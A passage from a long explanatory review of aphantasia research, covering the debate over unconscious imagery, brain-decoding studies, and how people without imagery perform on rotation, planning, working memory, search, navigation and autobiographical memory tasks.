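In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025), Michel, Morales and colleagues go further and suggest that most people with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When these people have to guess what is there, they do better than chance, so their brains must still be processing some of what reaches their eyes. On this view, people with aphantasia fall back on words and other methods mainly because they are unaware of their images. They can still reason with the information in those images, a combination that Michel and colleagues call "blank access".

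Those who think people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them have three reasons. First, some people with aphantasia are as accurate as anyone at mentally rotating shapes, and take longer the further the shape has to turn, which would be odd if they had nothing picture-like to turn. Second, people with aphantasia don't seem to be bad at introspection in general, since many of them lack only visual imagery and give sensible reports about the rest of their inner lives. Third, researchers can tell from activity in the visual cortex what people with aphantasia are trying to imagine or remember. The rotation argument is weaker than it looks, because spatial imagery might be enough for turning a shape, so the case depends mostly on the brain recordings.

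### How to look for an image in brain activity

Brain decoding usually starts with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers scan a participant over many trials of looking at, for example, horizontal or vertical stripes. They use most of the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns which pattern of activity goes with which stripes, and test it on the rest. If the classifier labels 70% of the test recordings correctly when guessing would give 50%, the activity contains information about the stripes.

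The same method works on recordings of people imagining stripes. If it succeeds, brain activity differs depending on what the person is trying to imagine, but the difference need not be an image. Silently saying "red" on some trials and "green" on others might also produce two distinguishable patterns.

Cross-decoding is a more demanding test. Researchers train the classifier only on recordings of people seeing the stripes, then apply it to recordings of people imagining them. This can succeed only if imagining the stripes produces some of the same activity as seeing them.

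In people with ordinary imagery, brain activity during imagining partly resembles brain activity during seeing. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) describes rare recordings from single neurons in the temporal lobe, many of which had similar preferences among objects whether the person was seeing or imagining them. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), the overlap is strong for what kind of thing a person is imagining and weak for exactly where each part of it would fall in the visual field.

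Christian Scholz and his colleagues have proposed criteria for unconscious imagery, which Monzel and colleagues summarise. Brain activity should occur in the relevant sensory system, differ between imagining an apple and imagining a banana, and resemble the activity produced by seeing the apple. It should also influence behaviour as conscious images do, for instance by priming binocular rivalry. These criteria are strict, but without something like them, "unconscious imagery" could refer to any brain activity that accompanies a thought about a visible object.

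### Stripes in the primary visual cortex

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, applied both kinds of decoding to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain where visual signals first reach the cortex. V1's layout preserves the layout of the scene. The study included 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery, according to *Mind blindness decoded*, a University of New South Wales press release (Matson, 2025). In the scanner, participants either looked at coloured stripes or tried to imagine them.

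A classifier trained and tested on attempts to imagine did equally well in both groups. V1 activity in people with aphantasia therefore depended on what they were trying to imagine, although they reported little or no imagery.

The activity was unusual in two ways. Signals from each half of a scene normally go to the opposite hemisphere, but in people with aphantasia, the activity related to imagining was on the same side as the pattern they were trying to imagine. Cross-decoding also failed in people with aphantasia, though it worked in people with imagery. Zhang, Liang and Zhou report an accuracy of 26.2% for the first group and 43.9% for the second. If the classifier had four options (two patterns, each on the left or the right), guessing would give 25%.

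Joel Pearson, one of Chang's co-authors, told Matson that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. This is a change of emphasis for Pearson, who had earlier taken the lack of rivalry priming as a sign that they have no images. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that brain activity unlike that of seeing should not count as imagery, conscious or not. Chang's team had described the activity more neutrally in an earlier conference abstract, *Reliable and predictive non-perceptual representations in primary visual cortex* (2023).

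In *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, the philosopher Andrea Blomkvist explains why the dispute is about more than terminology. She notes that Nanay introduced unconscious images to explain how people with aphantasia succeed at visual memory tasks. An image could help only if its content corresponded to what the person had seen, and then cross-decoding should have worked. Chang and colleagues suggest that the content may be present in a "warped" or "shifted" form. Blomkvist answers that the image would then have a different format from both seeing and conscious imagery, but the format was supposed to explain the memory and rotation results. She does not think one study refutes the hypothesis.

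Her conclusion about format may be premature. Someone could still measure distances on a map printed in mirror image, but a classifier trained on the ordinary version could fail completely. Since the activity in aphantasia was on the wrong side of the brain, researchers could swap the two hemispheres' data and run the cross-decoding again. If it then succeeded, the activity would have kept a picture-like layout. If it still failed, the activity might be an image distorted in some other way, but the claim that the image had shifted would be harder to defend.

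A more mundane explanation is that the participants moved their eyes. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* lists the lack of eye tracking among the study's limitations. If someone trying to imagine stripes on the left lets her gaze drift that way, anything visible at the centre of the screen is now to the right of her gaze. It therefore stimulates her left hemisphere, which is on the same side as the imagined stripes. Drifting gaze would less easily explain how the classifier told the patterns apart, unless her eyes also moved along the stripes.

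Takamura, Coustaty and colleagues (2026), in *Similar eye movements in aphantasia and visualizers during mental map exploration*, asked participants to explore an imagined map of France. Those with aphantasia tended to look toward the imagined locations, just as people with imagery did. The researchers suggest that people with aphantasia may have images but little awareness of them, but acknowledge that an effective non-visual strategy could produce the same eye movements. The second explanation seems at least as good, because someone who knows that Bordeaux is to the left of Paris can look left without picturing anything, and people with aphantasia usually report good spatial imagery.

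### Objects and remembered stripes

Another laboratory obtained the opposite result on cross-decoding. Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, scanned people with aphantasia while they looked at pictures of objects or tried to imagine them. He trained decoders on brain activity recorded while participants looked at the pictures, to estimate the simple and complex features that an artificial neural network extracts from a picture. When he applied the decoders to activity recorded while participants tried to imagine an object, they identified its category more often than chance. They were slightly less accurate than in people with typical imagery.

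The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Chang's team looked only at V1, while Horikawa used activity from across the visual cortex, including areas that respond to whole objects. He also compared the decoded features with averages for each category. If thinking of a leopard produces activity typical of leopards in general, that could be enough to pick the right category, even if the person has no image of any particular leopard. Zhang, Liang and Zhou's observation that seeing and imagining overlap mainly in meaning fits this explanation. Horikawa's result is still evidence against the claim that seeing and imagining never produce shared visual activity in people with aphantasia, but he warns against treating decodable activity as evidence of conscious experience.

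Memory for something just seen provides a different test, because participants don't have to create an image from nothing. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (Weber, Christophel and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 people with weak imagery and 20 with strong imagery. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches in succession, then a number indicating which one to remember. After ten seconds with only a dot on the screen, they rotated a new patch to match the remembered tilt. There were forty possible tilts, only 4.5 degrees apart, so a label such as "nearly vertical" would not have been precise enough.

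Weber and colleagues could reconstruct the remembered tilt from early visual cortex equally well in both groups. The cue came after both patches had disappeared, so the result cannot simply be a trace of the last thing the person saw. In both groups, the information in the visual cortex was also closely related to how precisely people remembered the tilt. Michel and colleagues cite this as evidence that people with aphantasia have images they are unaware of.

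The weak group, however, averaged 40.75 on the VVIQ, well above the usual cut-offs for aphantasia, so most of these people probably had faint images. Weber and colleagues suggest that the information could contribute to performance even in people with no imagery, but the group cannot have included many such people. Holding something just seen in mind may also be easier than calling it up from long-term memory, and some people may be able to do only the first.

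Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?*, scanned only four people, three of whom had aphantasia. The researchers could decode the tilt of stripes from activity in early visual cortex when these participants saw it, remembered it or tried to imagine it. In the imagining condition, participants saw double-headed arrows and had to imagine stripes tilted the same way, so they might have kept the arrow's tilt in mind instead. Hong and Yoon do not report whether a classifier trained on activity during seeing could decode the tilt during imagining, which is the comparison in dispute.

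Weber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Keogh and Pearson, which suggests that people with strong and weak imagery remember in different ways. Irrelevant visual input during the delay made people with strong imagery less accurate, but had no such effect on people with weak imagery. If people with weak imagery were relying on an unnoticed picture in the visual cortex, the input should have interfered with that too. A person could perhaps store the tilt in several forms and use whichever survives. A classifier might then find a visual trace that the person didn't need to answer correctly.

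### Beyond the early visual cortex

Most of these experiments focus on early visual cortex, which may not be where an image becomes conscious. Monzel and colleagues mention patients who still had imagery after damage to primary visual cortex (V1). If people can have images without a working V1, the kind of activity found there in people with aphantasia may do little to explain why they experience no imagery.

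In *Aphantasia and the Mechanisms of Visual Mental Imagery*, Bartolomeo (2026) argues instead that imagery arises from an exchange between frontal and parietal regions that control attention, high-level visual areas on the underside of the temporal lobe, and a small region in the left hemisphere called the fusiform imagery node. The node probably links what things look like with what people know about them. On his view, people with congenital aphantasia have the visual representations but have impaired access to them.

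The evidence for this account includes seven-tesla brain scans, which show finer detail than ordinary hospital scans. Liu (2026) summarises the main findings in *Neural model of conscious mental imagery*. In people with aphantasia, activity in the fusiform node was less closely coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex. The ventral attention network, which normally redirects attention to unexpected events, behaved abnormally when they tried to imagine something, and Liu suggests that it may interrupt these attempts. Brain activity during seeing and imagining also did not overlap in some high-level visual areas. This lack of overlap resembles what Chang's team found in V1, but it is hard to reconcile with Horikawa's findings.

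Older scans had also suggested that the difference involves control regions. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes work by Fraser Milton and colleagues in which people with very vivid imagery had stronger connections between prefrontal and visual regions than people with aphantasia did. When participants visualised famous faces and places, frontal and parietal areas were less active in the aphantasic group than in the others.

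Brain injuries can show whether a region is necessary for imagery, which scans of healthy people cannot. In 2025, Kutsche and colleagues examined twelve cases of people who had lost their imagery after a brain lesion. According to *Neuroscience and Brain Mechanisms of Aphantasia*, an unsigned online summary of this research, all the lesion sites were connected to the left fusiform node. Damage in different places could therefore have the same result by disturbing one network. But twelve cases is a small number, and a region with many connections would also be linked to a good share of lesions that leave imagery intact. The patients had also once had imagery, and people with lifelong aphantasia may lack it for other reasons.

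Another study by Takamura's group, *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations* (2026), compared the brain structure of people with and without lifelong aphantasia. The groups differed in pathways and regions linking the frontal and temporal lobes, and in the cingulum, a tract that runs front to back near the midline. They did not differ reliably in early visual cortex or the main visual pathways. The researchers infer that aphantasia affects conscious access to visual representations, not the representations themselves. But a visual cortex with normal structure could still fail to receive the signals needed to form an image. The frontal and temporal differences could also result from living without imagery.

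Reduced communication between frontal and visual regions is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute. The frontal regions might be failing to start an image, or failing to make the person aware of one. Liu's model, as Monzel and colleagues describe it, also allows for something in between. It divides imagining into producing basic features such as colour and shape, binding them into an object, and amplifying the result until the person experiences it. If binding failed, someone would have visual information about a strawberry's colour and shape but no picture of a strawberry. That information could be enough to judge whether strawberries are darker than cherries. It would be misleading to say either that this person had an unconscious image or that they had nothing visual in mind.

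### Sounds and sentences

Images might also form when people aren't trying to produce them. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, Cabbai and colleagues (2024) played evocative sounds to blindfolded people in a scanner. Participants only listened in one condition, while in another the researchers told them to visualise what they heard.

When people with aphantasia simply listened, a classifier could tell from V1 activity which kind of sound they were hearing, although they reported no imagery. When they tried to visualise the sounds, the classifier did no better than chance. In people with imagery, the classifier did better when they tried, and the more vivid they said their images were, the better it did. Only people with imagery had information about the sounds in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

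The passive listening result is some of the best evidence that something visual can happen in aphantasia without the person noticing. It is not conclusive, because sounds might influence V1 without producing anything like a picture. The failure to decode sounds during deliberate attempts to visualise also conflicts with Chang's finding that such attempts leave a decodable trace in V1. The conflict may come from the tasks, since visualising a sound's source is very different from visualising stripes. But if people with aphantasia routinely formed hidden images, we would expect decoding to succeed in both.

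Reading provides a similar test. Many psychologists think that understanding a sentence briefly reactivates the sensory information it describes. Someone who has just read about an eagle in the sky, for example, tends to recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. Psycholinguists call this "mental simulation", although it involves much less than running a model to predict what would happen.

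In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, Speed and colleagues (2025) use aphantasia to argue that such reactivation does not depend on the ability to form images at will. They consider that people with aphantasia may have both voluntary and involuntary imagery but no conscious access to either. They also discuss Krempel and Monzel's proposal that there are several kinds of involuntary imagery. If so, people with no other imagery could still have the kind that helps with language.

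A reader who knows that flying birds spread their wings may expect that shape, and so respond faster to a picture of an eagle with spread wings, without forming a visual image, conscious or otherwise. The reading results would be stronger evidence of unconscious imagery if the same people also showed perception-like activity in the visual cortex as they read, and if that activity predicted how much faster they responded.

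### Did the participants try?

If people with aphantasia have unconscious images that guide their behaviour, those images should affect the tests described in the previous section. But trying to imagine a coloured pattern had almost no effect on which pattern they saw first, and trying to imagine something bright did not shrink their pupils. In 2022, Blomkvist used such results to argue against the hypothesis that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery.

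Michel and colleagues reply that the participants may never have formed the images. Someone who has never been aware of visualising anything can feel that an instruction to do so is impossible to follow. The experiments did not reward success or penalise failure, so some participants may not have followed the instruction. On this view, people with aphantasia do have unconscious imagery, but the instruction fails to elicit it.

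Some evidence suggests that people with aphantasia make an effort when told to imagine. In the pupil experiment, their pupils were wider when they had four shapes to think about than when they had one, though they could have been thinking about the shapes in words. The decoding results are further evidence that they do something when told to imagine. In Chang's experiment, the brain activity of people with aphantasia depended on the pattern they had to imagine, and those participants had shown little or no rivalry priming when the researchers selected them.

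Purkart and colleagues avoided the problem in their first task, in which people judged the direction of stripes without being told to imagine them. People with aphantasia still showed no priming. Michel and colleagues also respond to tests of this sort, suggesting that people with aphantasia may not use imagery when a task does not require it. Participants in this task did not need an image to judge whether the stripes were horizontal.

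Together, these replies make the hypothesis very hard to test. People with aphantasia may form no image when researchers ask for one because the request seems impossible, and none when researchers don't ask because nothing prompts them to. People with ordinary imagery apparently form an image in both situations. If people with aphantasia do so in neither, they differ in when they produce images as well as in whether they notice them. Michel and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that aphantasia is not fully functioning imagery without awareness. But the more differently the unconscious images work from ordinary ones, the less they can explain why people with aphantasia perform so normally.

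### "Just knowing" and guessing

Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, object to comparing aphantasia with blindsight. People with blindsight usually do only a little better than chance and often feel that they are guessing. People with aphantasia, by contrast, often do as well as anyone else on memory and spatial tasks and say they just know the answer. For example, they are aware that spinach is darker than lettuce, even if they cannot picture either.

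This difference is real, though people with aphantasia are not fully confident. In a 2023 experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo, described by Purkart and colleagues, they compared pairs of absent things, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. They were as accurate as other people but slower and less confident. Michel and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence, from a single person, that people with aphantasia judge their own visual memory less well. That person's accuracy also fell when the task demanded great precision.

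The objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens the hypothesis of hidden images. Someone can be certain of an answer without knowing how they arrived at it. Most people instantly recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but few could say which features of the sound they recognised. A person with aphantasia might likewise consult an unconscious image of spinach and be conscious only of the answer. Bartolomeo evidently sees no contradiction here, since his review attributes congenital aphantasia to impaired access to visual representations rather than their absence.

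People who "just know" that spinach is darker than lettuce may be using an image they are unaware of, but they may equally have no image. They may have learned it as a fact, the way they know which of two countries is larger. Researchers therefore need questions that people can't answer from stored facts.

### What would decide the matter

Michel and colleagues propose looking for a pattern found in blindsight. Patients with blindsight are worse at saying whether a stimulus was present than at choosing which of two displays contained it, and the gap is larger than in ordinary vision. Researchers could ask both kinds of question about remembered pictures. If people with aphantasia often denied remembering a detail but chose correctly when given two options, this would suggest that they had information they were unaware of, though it might be stored in words or some other form rather than as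 images.

To show that it takes the form of an image, researchers would need to combine several of the methods above. They could ask people who score 16 on the VVIQ to recall finely graded tilts or shades learned days earlier, so that neither a verbal label nor a trace of recent seeing would be enough. They could pay participants for accuracy and track their eye movements. After each trial, participants would report whether they had experienced even a flash of an image, because a perception-like pattern in the brain might otherwise reflect a faint conscious image that they were reluctant to call an image.

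If people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them, a classifier trained on brain activity during seeing should recover a remembered tilt even on trials when they report no image. If a participant remembers the tilt as ten degrees too steep, the tilt decoded from their visual cortex should also be too steep. Disrupting that activity, with a bright pattern or a magnetic pulse over the back of the head, should then make their answers less precise. If they remained equally precise without any perception-like activity, or after researchers had disrupted it, they would not be relying on a hidden image for that task.

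## How do people with aphantasia plan and solve spatial problems?

Whether or not they have hidden images, people with aphantasia need some way to work out how an object would look from behind, or which of several moves to make first. Such problems can involve storing a layout for a few seconds, transforming it in the mind, or planning, which means comparing the situations that different actions would produce. A person can be better at one of these than another, so someone could have an excellent memory for layouts and still plan badly.

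### Three tasks

In the classic mental rotation task, which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people see two drawings of bent shapes built from cubes and decide whether they show the same shape from different angles or two different shapes. When the shapes differ, they are often mirror images, so counting cubes doesn't help. Most people take longer the further one shape has to turn to line up with the other, as if they were turning a real object.

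The spatial span task tests storage. White squares appear on a black screen and some of them change colour, one after another. After a tone, the participant touches the same squares in the same order. The sequences grow from two squares to nine, and the test ends early if the participant fails three in a row. The span is the longest sequence the participant gets right.

The One Touch Stockings of Cambridge task also tests planning. The screen shows two arrangements of three coloured balls in stockings that can each hold all three. The balls stay still while the participant works out the smallest number of moves that would turn the lower arrangement into the upper one, then touches that number. Only one ball may move at a time, and only if no other ball lies on top of it.

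Suppose the left stocking holds a blue ball with a red one on top, the middle stocking holds a green ball, and the right stocking is empty. The goal is the same arrangement with red and blue swapped. One solution goes like this, with the balls in each stocking listed from the bottom up:

| Step | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blue, red | green | empty |
| Move red to the right | blue | green | red |
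| Move blue to the middle | empty | green, blue | red |
| Move red to the left | red | green, blue | empty |
| Move blue to the left | red, blue | green | empty |

The answer is four moves. The solver has to represent the three arrangements between the start and the goal herself, because they never appear on the screen. She also has to choose which arrangements to pass through. If she put blue on top of red in the right stocking, for example, she would have to move blue again to free red, and the solution would take five moves. A simulated series of states under a chosen series of actions is called a rollout, and she has to compare several rollouts to find the smallest number of moves.

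### Equal accuracy, with some slower answers

Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia*, gave these tasks to 20 people with lifelong aphantasia and 20 with ordinary imagery. The groups were similar in age and estimated intelligence. The experimenters told everyone not to use their hands or other body parts to help.

The groups were equally accurate on all three tasks. The median spatial span was seven squares in both groups. In the rotation task, both groups took longer when the angle was larger. In One Touch Stockings, they needed about the same number of attempts to reach the right answer, even on the hardest problems.

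The groups differed only in speed. People with aphantasia took roughly three quarters of a standard deviation longer on stockings problems that needed five or six moves. These differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) when the researchers corrected for comparing the groups at five levels of difficulty. Some people in the aphantasic group were also much slower than others.

In the same study, as mentioned earlier, only the people who scored 16 on the VVIQ were reliably slower at mental rotation. They made up 17 of the 20. Leaving out the other three only moved the p value from 0.07 to 0.03, so this is weak evidence of a threshold between having no imagery and having a trace of it. The researchers also advise caution because they ran many additional tests on this subgroup.

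Pounder and colleagues chose tasks that could help distinguish between possible sources of difficulty. Trouble with spatial span would suggest a problem with storage, trouble with both rotation and the stockings a problem with transforming what is in mind, and trouble with the stockings alone a problem with planning. The hints of slowness in both rotation and the stockings best fit a problem with transformation, but they are too weak to be conclusive. The equal accuracy does not rule out a difference between the groups, because with 20 people per group, a simple comparison has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

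### Rotation by more than one method

A larger study, *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024), found a clearer difference in rotation. It used one task with block shapes and another with a human figure (manikin) shown at different angles. People with aphantasia were slower than controls on both tasks but made fewer mistakes. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* presents this as a case in which careful reasoning works better than mental pictures, which may even get in the way.

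That is possible, but people who take more time usually make fewer mistakes whatever method they use. Researchers would need to give both groups the same amount of time to show that the method itself is better. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people with aphantasia are bad at rotation. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* found the same general pattern across earlier studies: people with aphantasia were at least as accurate as others but often slower. It also mentions a patient who said he solved rotation problems through a sense of space and movement.

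MX, who lost his imagery after a medical procedure, seems to have used different methods for different shapes. When Zeman's group first tested him with cube shapes, he was as accurate as the controls but, according to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, almost 40% slower. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that his response times rose between 0 and 40 degrees of rotation and then stayed roughly flat up to 160. He said he compared the angles of the two objects by eye, which takes about the same time whether the shape has turned a little or a lot.

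In *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia* (2022), Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues later gave MX a task in which he could not do this. A single letter (F, L, P or R) appeared for half a second, tilted by up to 150 degrees, and he had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. MX, then 71, and eleven men of similar age and intelligence each did 960 trials while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers looked for the rotation-related negativity, an electrical signal over the parietal cortex that begins about 350 milliseconds after the letter appears. It normally becomes more negative the further the letter is from upright.

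MX showed this signal with normal letters but not with mirror-reversed ones. He was still right about the reversed letters 94% of the time, the same as the controls. Tilting the reversed letters also slowed him less than it slowed them (an average of 94 milliseconds, compared with 197), though this difference was borderline.

Zhao and colleagues argue from this contrast that MX had not simply lost awareness of images he still formed. If he had, they reason, the signal should have appeared with both kinds of letter. The argument is weakened because they can't be sure that he never rotated the reversed letters. As they acknowledge, the signal is an average over many trials and could disappear if he began rotating at varying times or changed methods from trial to trial. The normal letters provide firmer evidence, since MX showed the usual neural sign of mental rotation with them despite reporting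 no images.

The same researchers repeated the cube task with MX. He got 61% right and the controls got 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so matching the controls didn't show much skill at the task. His response times again did not rise steadily with the angle.

People with aphantasia are also slower on some tasks that don't require rotation. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and Bartolomeo's *Probing the unimaginable* (2023), 44 people with aphantasia, 42 with typical imagery and 31 with unusually vivid imagery compared absent things, such as a beaver and a fox. The tasks covered shapes, colours, written words, faces and spatial relationships. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, the people with aphantasia were just as accurate, but they were slower in every domain except the spatial one.

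This exception fits the good spatial imagery that people with aphantasia usually report, but it makes their slowness at rotation harder to explain, since turning a shape is also a spatial operation. They may turn the shape as fast as other people and then take longer to check whether it matches, or they may be more careful. Response times for the whole task cannot distinguish between these explanations.

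### Holding a tilt in mind

Visual working memory is the ability to remember something for a few seconds after seeing it. Many psychologists have assumed that people do this by continuing to picture it. Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021) found in *Visual working memory in aphantasia* that people with aphantasia remembered as much as others but reported different strategies, such as putting what they had seen into words.

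People normally remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones, probably because of how the visual cortex represents them. The aphantasic group showed no reliable advantage for vertical and horizontal lines, which Keogh and colleagues took as further evidence that they were not using images. But vertical and horizontal are also the easiest tilts to name, so people who remembered the lines in words should have shown the advantage too. Its absence is therefore also evidence against the verbal explanation.

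Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022), in *Memory without Imagery*, tried to prevent people from using words to remember patterns. They noted that participants in the earlier experiments saw each pattern for at least a second, which might be long enough to describe it in words. So they showed a striped patch for only a quarter of a second, then covered it with random visual noise for a second. Nine seconds later, participants turned a wheel to match the remembered tilt. On half the trials, they also had to remember the positions of four dots during the delay, which took their attention away from the patch.

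The 20 people with aphantasia, all of whom scored 16 on the VVIQ, did about as well as 17 people with ordinary imagery. The average error across both groups was about 13 degrees without the dots and 19 degrees with them. The researchers had expected the aphantasic group to do worse, especially after the interruption. However, the evidence that the groups were equal was weak, favouring no difference by a factor of only 2.5.

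The brief display didn't rule out the use of words either. Knight and colleagues suggest that participants might have remembered a number of degrees or a time on a clock face. The noise stopped them from looking at the patch for longer, but on the uninterrupted trials they still had nine seconds to repeat "one o'clock" to themselves. Hour marks are 30 degrees apart, so a person who remembered every tilt as the nearest hour would be wrong by only 7.5 degrees on average, a smaller error than either group made.

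Reeder, Pounder and colleagues (2024) provided a better test in *Non-visual spatial strategies are effective for maintaining precise information* by asking people to detect finer differences, changes of 3, 6 or 10 degrees in the tilt of remembered stripes. Someone who remembered the tilt only as the nearest hour on a clock face would miss most of these changes. People with aphantasia did as well as people with typical imagery at every level of difficulty. They reported a strong preference for spatial and sensorimotor strategies over verbal ones. For example, they might remember where the end of a stripe pointed, or how a hand would feel held at that angle.

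These descriptions could be wrong, because people often can't say how they did a task. Researchers could check them by having participants repeat a word or make irrelevant hand movements during the delay, to see which makes their answers worse. We also shouldn't expect everyone with aphantasia to use the same method. In *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia* (2025), 45 people with aphantasia and 51 controls differed very little on average in reasoning and working memory. The researchers also sorted all the participants by their scores and reports, regardless of group, and found three profiles that differed in spatial and verbal thinking.

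Some results show a deficit. Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto (2018), in *Visual working memory performance in aphantasia*, described the woman mentioned earlier, whose accuracy dropped only when a task required great precision. *Mental Imagery abilities affect visual working memory performance* (2025) reports a broader deficit, with aphantasic participants doing worse in both of its experiments. In the first, participants had to find which item had changed in displays of coloured squares or complex fractal patterns. In the second, the items were real words or made-up ones, some of them unpronounceable.

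The participants with aphantasia did just as badly with things that are easy to name, such as colours and words, as with things that are not. If they had been using words to compensate, they should have done better with the nameable items. The experimenters conclude that imagery is critical for visual working memory, but a general difference between the groups, such as in attention or motivation, could also explain an equal deficit across such different materials. A similar task with sounds would help show whether the problem is specifically visual.

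*Aphantasia and visual working memory* (Knight, Milton and Zeman, 2026), the most recent work from Knight's group, reports two more behavioural studies designed to prevent compensation and a third study using brain decoding. Again, none found a significant difference between people with aphantasia and others. Most studies of working memory agree that people with aphantasia do about as well as others, but some experiments have found otherwise, so the question is not settled.

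### Looking for a particular thing

The evidence for a difference is more consistent in visual search. Someone looking for a red umbrella in a crowded hallway might find it faster by keeping a picture of it in mind. *Imagine, and you will find* (Monzel, Keidel and Reuter, 2021) tested this online with 531 people with aphantasia and 531 others of similar age. Participants read the name of a colour and had four seconds to picture it. They then saw the coloured outlines of two squares. One outline had a gap at the side, while the other had a gap at either the top or the bottom, and participants indicated which.

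People with aphantasia took 1,067 milliseconds on average to respond, and controls took 950. But both groups were faster when the square they needed had the colour they had just read about, and the benefit did not differ reliably between them, so the slower responses in aphantasia can't be due to the lack of an imagined colour to guide attention. Monzel and colleagues also doubt that all the controls followed the instruction to imagine, because about a third of each group seemed to choose at random when they later had to pick the shade they had been asked to picture.

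In *Where's Wanda?*, Monzel and Reuter used a more natural search task, in which people looked for objects hidden in detailed pictures. Those with aphantasia again took longer to find them, regardless of how long they had studied the object beforehand. Imagery affected search time more than age did, and about as much as general processing speed. A mental picture might direct the eyes towards likely places or help people recognise the object once they are looking at it, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

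In the priming task by Purkart and colleagues, people with aphantasia judged the direction of stripes about as fast as everyone else, so they are not slower at everything. This suggests that their slower search has something to do with finding or recognising a particular object, but given the colour experiment, the lack of a mental image need not be the cause.

### How much of this is planning?

Most of these tasks require no planning. Spatial span and the memory tasks with stripes mainly test storage. Mental rotation requires people to transform what they have in mind, but the drawings determine which way the shape must turn, so people have no alternative actions to compare.

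One Touch Stockings does require planning, and people with aphantasia solved even the problems with five or six moves as accurately as others. But this evidence is limited. Each person did only eight problems of that length. Both arrangements stayed on the screen, so participants only had to keep track of what they had changed. Pounder and colleagues did not prevent eye movements, so participants may have kept track partly by looking from one stocking to another. Some problems also have a shortcut. In the example above, red and blue must both leave the left stocking and come back, which takes at least four moves. A solver who notices this only needs to check that four are enough.

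Shortcuts probably don't explain good performance across the whole test, though. The result is reasonable evidence that people can work out several moves in advance without reporting any images, at least when the moves concern where things are. The colours are only there to tell the balls apart, and the task would be the same if the balls were numbered. Phillips's *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* therefore includes the test among the tasks that people can do with spatial strategies.

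Navigation depends more on what things look like. In *Aphantasia is associated with spatial memory and navigation difficulties*, Li, Coutrot and colleagues (2026) had 63 people with aphantasia and 99 controls play eight levels of Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of destinations. They also compared each participant with at least 1,200 other players of the same age and gender. People with aphantasia completed the easy levels in normal time but took substantially longer on the difficult ones, which had more complex routes.

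Li and colleagues conclude that imagery is important for navigation when people have to recall complex visual information. The difficult levels also require more planning, so the extra time could mean that people with aphantasia were worse at working out a route. But they could equally have planned a good route and then forgotten part of the map or failed to recognise a turning. Li (2025), in *Impoverished recall of sensory details along infrequently travelled routes in aphantasia*, provides some independent support for the second explanation. People with aphantasia remembered fewer sensory details of real routes they seldom took, which would leave them with less information to use at each junction, however good their plan.

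## How do people with aphantasia remember the past and imagine the future?

Forgetting what a seldom-used road looks like may be part of a wider difficulty with personal memory. *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* quotes a person with aphantasia who remembers almost no past events, not even a wedding and the births of children. It also reports that over 30% of the people with aphantasia in one of Zeman's surveys rated their memory for their own lives as poor. A good explanation also has to account for the majority who did not.

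### Knowing and reliving

Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts, from episodic memory, which is memory of events a person has lived through. A man may know as a fact that it rained at his wedding because his family still talks about it. He may also remember standing under the awning with the rain drumming overhead. Most people describe this second kind of remembering as partly reliving the event.

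In 2007, the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people store details of an event, such as who was there, where it happened and how it looked, and put them together again each time they remember it. They can also combine details from different events to imagine something that has not happened. Someone imagining next year's office party might place last year's colleagues in a canteen she has visited once. If the hypothesis is right, people who cannot retrieve how things looked should have sparse memories and equally sparse imagined futures.

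Questionnaire results fit this prediction. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia rated themselves much lower than others at remembering specific events, and said they were almost completely unable to imagine future events in sensory detail. They also rated their memory for facts lower, but by much less.

### Counting the details in a story

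The Autobiographical Interview assesses memory from people's descriptions of an event in their lives, rather than from their ratings of their own memory. Participants describe the event first without interruption and then with prompting. Scorers divide the transcript into separate pieces of information, called details. Internal details are about the event itself, including what happened, when and where, and what the person perceived, thought and felt. External details are everything else, such as general facts and side remarks. If someone says "We reached the lake on Saturday, the water was freezing, and my brother has always been the better swimmer", only the remark about the brother is external.

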